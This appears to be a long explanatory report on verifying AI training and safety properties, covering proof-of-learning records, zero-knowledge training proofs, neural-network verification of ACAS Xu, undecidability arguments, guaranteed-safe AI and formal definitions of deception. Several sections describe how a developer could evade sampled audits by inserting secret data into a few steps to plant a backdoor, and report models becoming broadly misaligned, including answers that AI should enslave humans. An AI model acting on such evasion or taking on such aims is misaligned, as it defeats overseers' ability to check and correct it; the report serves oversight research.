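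A proof of compliance with a perplexity limit shows that a particular base model predicts a particular text no better than an agreed level. Unlike a compute cap, the limit would still apply to a model that reached the same loss with less compute. But it does not cover anything done to the model after pretraining.

Both limits also leave out what a model has been trained to do. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a base model, then trains one to refuse to help with cyberattacks and the other to carry them out, using the same amount of compute for each. Both copies have the same total training compute and base perplexity, so an overseer with only proofs of those two numbers could not tell which copy was which.

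Baker and colleagues accept that even when a limit can be reliably verified, someone must separately analyze whether it meets the policy's aim. That analysis has hardly begun for perplexity. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. That is a reason for a developer to stop at 0.70 and examine the model more closely, but nobody has shown that a model at 0.71 is safe.

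## Certifying how a model was trained

If a developer trained one of two models with the same compute and perplexity to carry out cyberattacks, an overseer could usually identify it from the training data, provided the overseer could be certain which data the developer used. The overseer therefore needs to check that the weights came from the claimed data by the claimed procedure.

Training a model is a specified computation. It normally begins with random weights and repeats the same kind of *step* many thousands of times. In each step, a program reads a batch of examples, calculates gradients and adjusts the weights slightly. An overseer could check a developer's claim about how a model was trained by repeating the whole run, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing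 power as all the developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run by repeating small parts of it.

### Keeping a training record

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a record that lets a developer show it did the work of training a model, for use in ownership disputes such as those following a theft. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals. It also saves the training settings, a list of the examples used in each step and hashes of those examples. A verifier later loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps that follow it and compares the result with the next checkpoint. To save effort, the verifier repeats only the stretches where the weights changed most, because Jia and colleagues expected a forgery to be easiest to detect there. If the developer started from an existing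 model, that model needs its own record.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to regulation and treaties. Each chip would occasionally log a copy of the weights in its memory, and the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. Inspectors could then enforce rules about, for example, whether the training data can include code for cyberattacks or what share of the steps can use reinforcement learning.

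A record also has to fix the random numbers that training software uses to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A developer who could choose these numbers freely might search for initial weights or a data order that makes a false dataset appear to lead to the real weights. Choi and colleagues therefore require the developer to derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset, so that changing even one bit of the data unpredictably changes both the initial weights and the order.

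Choi and colleagues also found a test for false records. Language models predict a text slightly better just after training on it, and the effect then fades. In a genuine record, the effect for each batch of data should therefore be strongest in the next checkpoint. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training run. The test can expose data that the developer claims to have used but didn't, though not extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. When the team secretly added 5% of data from another source to one stretch of a run, the test missed the change, but repeating that stretch of training revealed it.

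Early schemes of this kind could be forged, and *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a forgery could take less computation than honest training. Choi and colleagues designed their tests to catch every attack published by then, but they don't claim that the tests are provably secure. A small amount of secret data in a few stretches can still escape detection, and that may be enough to insert a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data, so nobody can hash the data in advance.

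### Repeating a step exactly

The rounding differences that can change a model's answers can also stop an honest developer's training record from matching a rerun of the training. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows that two Nvidia chips can give different results even for the same sum of four products, with the A100 giving 0.0020 and the L40S giving 0. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these differences accumulate. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training runs on three types of GPU diverged even with the same software and random seed.

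Jia and colleagues dealt with this by accepting any result within a set distance of the recorded weights, which also leaves room for small falsifications. Later methods aim for an exact match:

- **Recording the rounding.** Srivastava and colleagues have the developer calculate at higher precision and note which way it rounded wherever another chip might round differently. An auditor who copies those choices gets identical weights. The team tested this on models of up to 117 million parameters.
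- **Fixing the arithmetic.** Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters using software that adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence. Anyone can repeat any step on a single ordinary machine and get the same bits.
- **Imitating the chip.** Badash and colleagues worked out how several Nvidia chips add and round, and reproduced their matrix products exactly on an ordinary processor. The developer does not have to change its training software, but the auditor needs to know which chip it used.

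Exact matches make disputes easier to settle. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor repeats the run, and both sides hash their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With a million checkpoints, 20 comparisons are enough to find the first one that differs, and a judge has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

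The auditor in that scheme still has to pay for a second training run. Donaghy and colleagues want to divide the work among many volunteers who each check a few steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead has the developer's machines record a fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeat a random sample of steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The fast version relies on the engineering assumption that the developer cannot copy or alter a scrambled program running on its own computers. That assumption may not hold against a government.

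Most of these methods also require the developer to reveal confidential information to someone. Donaghy and colleagues published all their data and code, which a commercial developer would be unlikely to do. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) done by an outside company. Its records stay sealed until the auditor selects part of the training run, and the auditor then sees the checkpoints and data for that part.

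### Proving training in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof could keep the data and weights secret, but proofs of training have been extremely slow. Garg and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 250,000 records in two or three seconds, but the proof took about an hour. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer proves once that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any stated calculation on the data or the weights.

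*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model scores on chosen texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations it covered took 131 seconds to prove. This resembles the proof of perplexity discussed earlier, and it does not establish which data or procedure produced the weights.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to cover the training itself. They cite an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of a run by about 500,000. Their design adds an estimated 2–10%, mainly because the developer proves only randomly chosen parts. It works as follows:

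1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a *training specification*. This is a machine-readable description of one complete step, including the model's layers, the number formats and the order of additions. The auditor sees only its hash.
2. During training, the chips commit to six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Each entry in the record depends on the previous one, so the developer cannot change it later.
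3. Taps on the network hash the data that passes between machines. Without these independent observations, the developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.
4. The auditor signs the finished record and then reveals a random seed, which it had committed to before training. The seed determines which steps and values the developer must prove.
5. The developer repeats the chosen calculations on its own chips and proves that the results agree with the specification, the commitments and the network observations.

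Earlier systems translate a model into a finite field, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the actual floating-point operations. Their method splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then checks the multiplication, addition and rounding as relations between whole numbers. This takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

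Rounding rules out Freivalds' check here, so the auditor picks 4,605 entries of a matrix product at random, and the developer proves that each one is correct. If 1% of the entries in the product are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is about 10⁻²⁰.

The design yields three types of proof. A *genesis proof* shows that the committed procedure runs, by taking a first step on examples the auditor picks from the committed dataset. *Step proofs* cover randomly chosen parts of the run. *Ex-ante attestations* are promises the developer makes before training and that later proofs enforce. For example, the developer might promise that the run will stay under a compute limit, use no reinforcement learning, or contain less than a set share of data that a public classifier flags.

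### What the estimates leave out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their costs on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, and assume a training budget of $100 million. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable would cost $1.6–8.2 million, and computing the commitments $0.5–1.5 million. They suggest the following checks for a run of 100,000 steps, with times for 1,024 GPUs:

| What the developer proves | Time | Cost of each | Number of checks |
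|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A complete step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget. This is enough to catch large-scale fraud. If half the steps used undeclared data, seven random checks of the input data would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such step.

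Catching subtler changes takes far more checks. According to the paper, if 1% of the steps are false, checking 1,000 random steps has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing all the false ones. But the suggested budget pays for checking only ten complete steps, and checking 1,000 would cost $14 million. Even with 1,000 checks, a developer who slipped secret data into just ten of the 100,000 steps would have a 90% chance of escaping detection. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to create a backdoor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that a single bad step will probably go undetected.

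Several of the estimates are also uncertain. The figure for repeatable arithmetic comes from a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. The storage estimate of 81 terabytes covers the weights from only 100 steps. Saving the weights from all 100,000 steps would take about 81 petabytes, although the developer could save fewer checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. Hardware faults could introduce 100 to 1,000 errors into a run of this size, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as faults.

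Nobody has yet proved cryptographically that the gradients for a full language model were calculated correctly in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of 13 open problems and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. Two months earlier, Ansari ranked cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware-level methods for governing AI.

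The design currently covers only the pretraining of models that use all their weights for every token. It does not cover mixture-of-experts models, runs spread over several data centres, or reinforcement learning after pretraining. The exclusion of reinforcement learning matters particularly to an overseer interested in a model's character, since developers use later training to shape how a model responds to requests.

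### From a perfect record to a model's aims

Even if engineers solved all these problems and an overseer received a flawless record of every example and step, including the later training, the overseer would still have to work out what kind of model the data produces. Experiments have shown how misleading the data can be.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight selected questions on other subjects, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. In January 2026, *Nature* published an expanded version, *Training large language models on narrow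 tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

In a control experiment, the team trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That copy showed almost no broad misalignment. An ex-ante attestation based on a classifier for security flaws in the assistant's code would still give the same figure for both datasets. A better classifier could take the request into account, but somebody would first have to know that the request mattered.

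Researchers have since begun to explain the effect. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that becoming harmful in general is a more stable and efficient way for a model to fit such data than becoming harmful in only one field. If that is right, overseers can treat narrowly harmful data as a warning sign. But the explanation came from training models and studying the results, and it does not let anyone calculate from a new dataset how the finished model will behave.

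Overseers can at least see that flawed code is bad, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A filter removed everything except plain numbers in a fixed format. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

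Misalignment spread in the same way. The team used a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student further from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A reader therefore needs to know which model wrote the lists, because searching them for owls won't help.

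A training record could contain that information. Jia and colleagues already require a record for any model whose weights serve as a starting point, and an overseer could require one for any model that writes training data. The overseer could then ban data from misaligned teachers, but enforcing the ban would require knowing whether a teacher was misaligned, which is the same question the overseer had about the model being trained.

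In principle, a complete training record determines the final weights exactly, since anyone with enough computing power could use it to recompute them. The record therefore cannot imply anything about the model's aims that the weights don't already imply. Nobody knows how to compute those aims from either the record or the weights, so auditors search finished models for hidden objectives directly.

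Certified training can still rule out particular causes of bad behaviour. If the record is sound and the checks cover every step, then no insider added secret examples and the developer did not quietly train the model further before releasing it. If the checks cover just a sample of steps, an overseer can be confident only that neither happened on a large scale.

A record is also useful after a model has misbehaved. Investigators could go back to the last checkpoint before the model saw some suspect data, repeat the training without that data, and see whether the misbehaviour disappears. This would be quick for a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples, but if the suspect data came early in pretraining, it could take almost as much compute as the original run.

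## Proving a written safety property: aircraft collision avoidance and guaranteed-safe AI

Nobody can calculate a large language model's aims, but engineers have proved safety properties of much smaller networks with narrower tasks. The best-known are part of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and issues one of five advisories. Four are turns (left or right, weak or strong), and the fifth is "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can stay on course.

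ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a concern because certified aircraft electronics have little memory. Engineers then trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, and together the networks used less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over that many random encounters would be consistent with a failure rate of two in a million. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) set out to cover every possible encounter of a given kind.

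### A condition written as inequalities

Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height. It has five inputs, 300 nodes in six hidden layers, and about 13,000 parameters. It scores each piece of advice, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

One of the conditions that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It applies to every input that satisfies all of these inequalities:

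- The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite.
- The aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more.
- The intruder is flying at 960 feet per second or more.

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

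A proof can cover all these inputs because each node does only simple arithmetic. It adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Once we fix which nodes receive positive numbers, the network is linear, and we can use linear programming, a standard method, to check whether any input in that case breaks the condition. For example, take a network with two nodes that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x). If x is 0 or more, the result is x − 0, and if x is negative, it is 0 − (−x). Both equal x, so checking two cases proves that the output equals the input for every number.

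A network with 300 nodes has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids checking nearly all of them. It lets some nodes break the ReLU rule temporarily while it searches for a violation of the safety property, repairs those nodes one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when a node keeps needing repair. In 7.8 hours, with about 52,000 splits, it proved the head-on condition for all 42 networks that the condition was meant for.

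Six of the ten conditions held on every network tested. The other four had mixed results, shown here with the head-on condition for comparison:

| Situation | Condition | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching | Advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
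| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the 1 network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

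Reluplex found inputs that violated two of the conditions, and people had to decide in each case whether the network or the condition was at fault. In the last row, the network disagreed with the original table on one input, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the third row turned out to be acceptable because the condition was stricter than safety required. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, which can give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

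The proof of the head-on condition shows that the networks never classify that situation as safe, but not that the aircraft will avoid a collision. At those speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in less than a second, and the strongest turn the system can advise is three degrees per second. To prove that they will avoid a collision, Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an existing analysis of which situations are safe. They also acknowledge that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so its results are not fully guaranteed.

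### The size of networks in verification today

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its inclusion does not mean that any tool verified it.

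Many of these problems are also narrower than the ACAS Xu conditions. A typical one is to determine whether any tiny change to a particular picture could change the label the network gives it. A proof that no such change exists doesn't show that the label was right, or that the network would handle another picture equally well.

Rounding can make a violation close to the boundary appear on one machine but not another. The contest organisers settle such cases by running every claimed violation with fixed versions of the software.

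Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the FlashProve tests, has about 2,900 times as many parameters as the largest network in the contest. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to be useful.

### Undefined, undecidable and too costly

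People who say that nobody can prove an AI system safe may mean that nobody can define the safety property, that no algorithm can decide it for every program, or that deciding it would take too much computation. The argument that proofs can reach only proxies for "no deceptive goals" depends on the first obstacle. The other two arise only after someone has written the property down.

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "attack", even though the property is clear. For any program M and input i, one can write a new program N that silently runs M on i and then prints "attack". N prints the word if and only if M stops on i. An algorithm that could always determine whether a program prints "attack" could therefore also determine whether any given program stops on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

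Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, provided that some programs have it and others don't. The proof uses a similar trick:

1. Consider a program that never outputs anything, and suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.)
2. Choose a program G that does have the property.
3. Write a program N that takes an input y, runs M on i, and, if M stops, runs G on y.
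4. If M stops, N behaves exactly like G and has the property. If M never stops, N never outputs anything and lacks it.

An algorithm that could decide whether N has the property would again reveal whether M stops.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. It assumes a judge function J that accepts or rejects any output, given the input. No algorithm can decide, for every possible AI program, whether J would accept all of its outputs. This result assumes that J already defines acceptable behaviour exactly, so it does not explain why nobody has managed to write such a definition.

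Cost is a problem even for networks that always stop. Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that breaks a condition on a ReLU network is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a machine can check quickly. They did this by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU node can help compute

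1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. In a puzzle with n clauses, the results add up to n only if all the clauses are true. (Extra nodes keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast method for finding an input that gives n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a fast method that always works.

This result concerns the worst case. Reluplex could handle the 300-node ACAS Xu networks because most of the possible cases never came up. Larger networks may be out of reach today and become manageable with better tools, as the ACAS Xu networks did. Before Reluplex, the largest networks anyone had verified were about a tenth of their size.

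Even when a property is undecidable in general or takes a lot of computation to decide, there can still be a proof that a particular system has it, and a verifier can check that proof once someone finds it. But nobody yet knows what statement to prove for "no deceptive goals".

### Building systems so that they can be verified

Rice's theorem rules out a test for alignment that works for all programs, but engineers can choose which programs to build. Melo and colleagues therefore argue that alignment should be a guaranteed feature of a system's architecture instead of something developers try to establish afterwards. If developers start with provably aligned components and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, all of the infinitely many systems they can build will be aligned too.

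The 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* describes a simple way to ensure that every output an AI system gives passes a check, J. The system runs J on each output before releasing it. If J rejects the output, the system instead gives a fixed reply that J is known to accept. The guarantee holds whatever the model's weights are, as long as the model and J always finish running.

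This answers the objection from undecidability. It works well for the preprint's example, in which an image classifier must report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and the system cuts off anything outside that range. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, J would have to recognise harmful advice in any conversation. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining J is the main practical difficulty. A developer could train a neural network to act as J, but the proof would then establish only that this network accepted every reply, which is a proxy for the replies being harmless.

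The method is also harder to apply to agents, which act repeatedly. If J evaluates one output at a time, an agent could copy a password in one step and send it to a stranger in another, and neither step would look harmful by itself. J would have to evaluate whole sequences of actions, and the system would need to limit their length so that it always finishes.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues. It accepts that an algorithm can check any single finite system, but points out that the check may take an impractical amount of computation. No algorithm can certify a property for all possible finite systems at once, or predict in general whether a system that rewrites its own code will still be safe after the next rewrite.

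These further theorems also concern arbitrary systems and arbitrary rewrites. An overseer usually has to decide about one model on known hardware, and could refuse every update that does not come with its own proof. This rule would block some safe updates because nobody could find a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita counts this kind of restriction as a sacrifice because the system can no longer change arbitrarily, but an overseer may well consider that an advantage.

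### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying this approach to advanced AI. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. In their framework, a guarantee needs three things:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
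- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The ACAS Xu proofs needed no world model because their conditions involve only the networks' inputs and outputs. To prove that aircraft will not collide, engineers would have to add a world model describing how aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are and how the intruder might behave. The guarantee would then depend on that model. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, so a proof covering n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system stays safe. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

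With this approach, an overseer would not need to know whether a model had deceptive goals, provided that a verifier had to approve every output before it took effect and approval actually ruled out harm. But somebody would have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

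Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 3 covers handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express, which is where the ACAS Xu conditions would belong. Level 7 is a complete description of what people might want in every situation. They also warn that a proxy for harm may work well in normal conditions and fail once a capable system starts optimising for it.

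### A worked example: a DNA synthesiser

DNA synthesisers make DNA to order, and a customer could misuse one to produce a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues include screening these orders among their proposed uses. In a 2023 proposal that they summarise, two of the authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had already suggested machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. How feasible such a guarantee is depends on whether it covers a fixed list of pathogens or anything harmful:

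| Part | Block listed pathogens | Block anything harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | For example, the machine never makes DNA that matches a listed pathogen over 50 or more consecutive letters | The machine never makes DNA whose risk of causing harm is above a set limit |
| World model | How the machine's hardware carries out the software's instructions | How any DNA sequence could affect human health |
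| Verifier | Proofs about the software and hardware | Proofs about the biological effects of each sequence |

Engineers could build the first version with methods that exist or are within reach. Biologists would supply the list, and programmers would write the matching rule and prove that the machine's software always enforces it. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, far too many to test, but the proof would cover them all. Engineers would also have to stop anyone from bypassing the software by tampering with the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro want to build such systems from simple hardware parts, each with its own proof and a reliable way to reveal tampering.

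The guarantee would be useful but limited, because a new pathogen not on the list would pass and the proof would still be valid. Biologists would have to keep updating the list and decide how close a match must be to count.

In the second version, the world model would have to predict disease from a DNA sequence. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists do not yet know the function of much of the genetic material in the human body. A complete theory of physics would not be enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

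The specification is also difficult to write. Dalrymple and colleagues want the machine to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen and accept those that benefit health. The same viral gene might be used in a weapon or a vaccine, so the right decision would depend on who was ordering it and why, which a model of biology can't reveal.

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI have answered this criticism by pointing to the narrower goal of blocking certain pathogens. That is a good answer for the first version, but the detailed example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the second, to which the criticism still applies.

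### Objections to the wider programme

Hatfield-Dodds supports some use of formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. One objection is that model weights are too large and complicated to reason about. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a verifier can check a model's outputs without analyzing its weights. This works well when the output is a computer program or an engineering design, because the check can take as long as necessary before anyone uses the output. It is much less helpful for conversation, where each reply would need a proof about its effect on the reader.

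Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. That effort might be better spent studying the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can plan reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

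The point about explicit assumptions is convincing, but the argument from planning is weaker. It gives us reason to think that a dangerous AI system would have an accurate model of the world somewhere in its weights, but an overseer would need a model that people could read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both easy to understand and highly accurate. They suggest allowing for a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. This makes the guarantee safer but harder to obtain, since a verifier could approve almost none of a chatbot's answers if it had to allow for anything a reader might do with them.

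A customer who receives a proof that a design is safe also has to know that their device follows that design. Commitments and attestations can help, but someone still has to inspect the device for manufacturing defects.

Some advocates hope that developers will use AI to write ordinary, verified software and rely on that software instead of general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks. An AI tool also may not remain only a tool, because a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a program carry out each answer.

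The two sides disagree less than the title of Hatfield-Dodds's talk suggests. Both want to use verification alongside other methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that partial successes, such as verified security software, would be valuable even if their most ambitious plans failed.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding this work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks what the AI does.

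ARIA has since dropped part of that plan. In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI models because it expected many of the abilities it needed to arrive soon without its help. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

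Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can often specify what they want, for instance that one program can never read another's memory. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified software components, including seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers. One test system was a crewed helicopter. The main drawback was the human work required, which grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA expects AI to help most with this work.

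ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not because an experiment failed, so the change does not show that gatekeepers are impossible. But an overseer should not expect the programme to produce a way of verifying general-purpose models before it ends.

### Proofs by AI and the remaining work on specifications

AI systems have made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce, as in the work on the Signal messaging protocol, and they also write verifiers. Two people used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over two months to build the verifier that came second in the 2026 contest.

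Verifying a neural network is NP-complete in the worst case, but a clever prover can often find a shortcut that reduces the computation needed. One kind of shortcut is a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose engineers want to prove that a controller always brings a machine to rest. They could look for a quantity, similar to energy, that falls at every step until the machine stops. An AI system can search for a formula for this quantity, and a small, trusted program can check that it works. Nobody needs to trust the AI system, because a wrong formula would fail the check.

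AI can also help people write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose new ones, criticise existing ones, and find cases in which two candidates disagree. For the DNA synthesiser, a model could help biologists choose between a rule based on matches of 50 letters and one based on 30 by listing harmless genes that only the stricter rule would block.

Software can catch some mistakes in a specification. Suppose a programmer mistypes the head-on condition for ACAS Xu, requiring a distance of at least 1,800 feet and at most 1,500 feet. No input satisfies both limits, so every network passes, including one that always outputs "clear of conflict". A verifier can detect this mistake by checking whether any input meets the condition. It can also test the specification on networks known to be faulty.

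These checks do not show whether a specification covers everything that matters. If the engineers forgot about intruders approaching from behind, every condition they wrote could still be consistent, applicable and true of the network. An AI system might notice the omission, and its suggestion would be useful even if the system were not trusted, because people can recognise a missed danger once they see it. But if the system found nothing to add, the overseer's only evidence that the list was complete would be the system's own claim.

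Ammann expects this problem to become more important as proofs become easier to produce. People will have less reason to examine the proofs, and trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. ARIA is funding tools to help people review these, such as by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

These methods could partly help an overseer check a model for deceptive goals. Suppose an AI system proposed an exact condition on a model's weights, claimed that any model meeting it had no deceptive goals, and proved that its own weights met it. The overseer could check the proof with a small program, without trusting the system. But no program could confirm that the condition ruled out deception. The overseer would have to judge that, and the condition would have come from the system under suspicion.

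## Looking for deceptive goals: definitions and audits

Exact definitions of deception exist. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most developed, using a *structural causal game*. This is a diagram of the chance events, decisions and payoffs in a situation, with arrows showing what influences what and probabilities for the chance events. If a machine could apply this definition to a language model, we would know how to write "no deceptive goals" as a checkable condition.

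### A definition that works in small games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and test it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false;
- S does not believe the proposition.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that the proposition is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning that it would have been content with the other policy if the outcome had been certain anyway.

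In one of their games, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T scores one point for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one. S scores two points for not being attacked, and one point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

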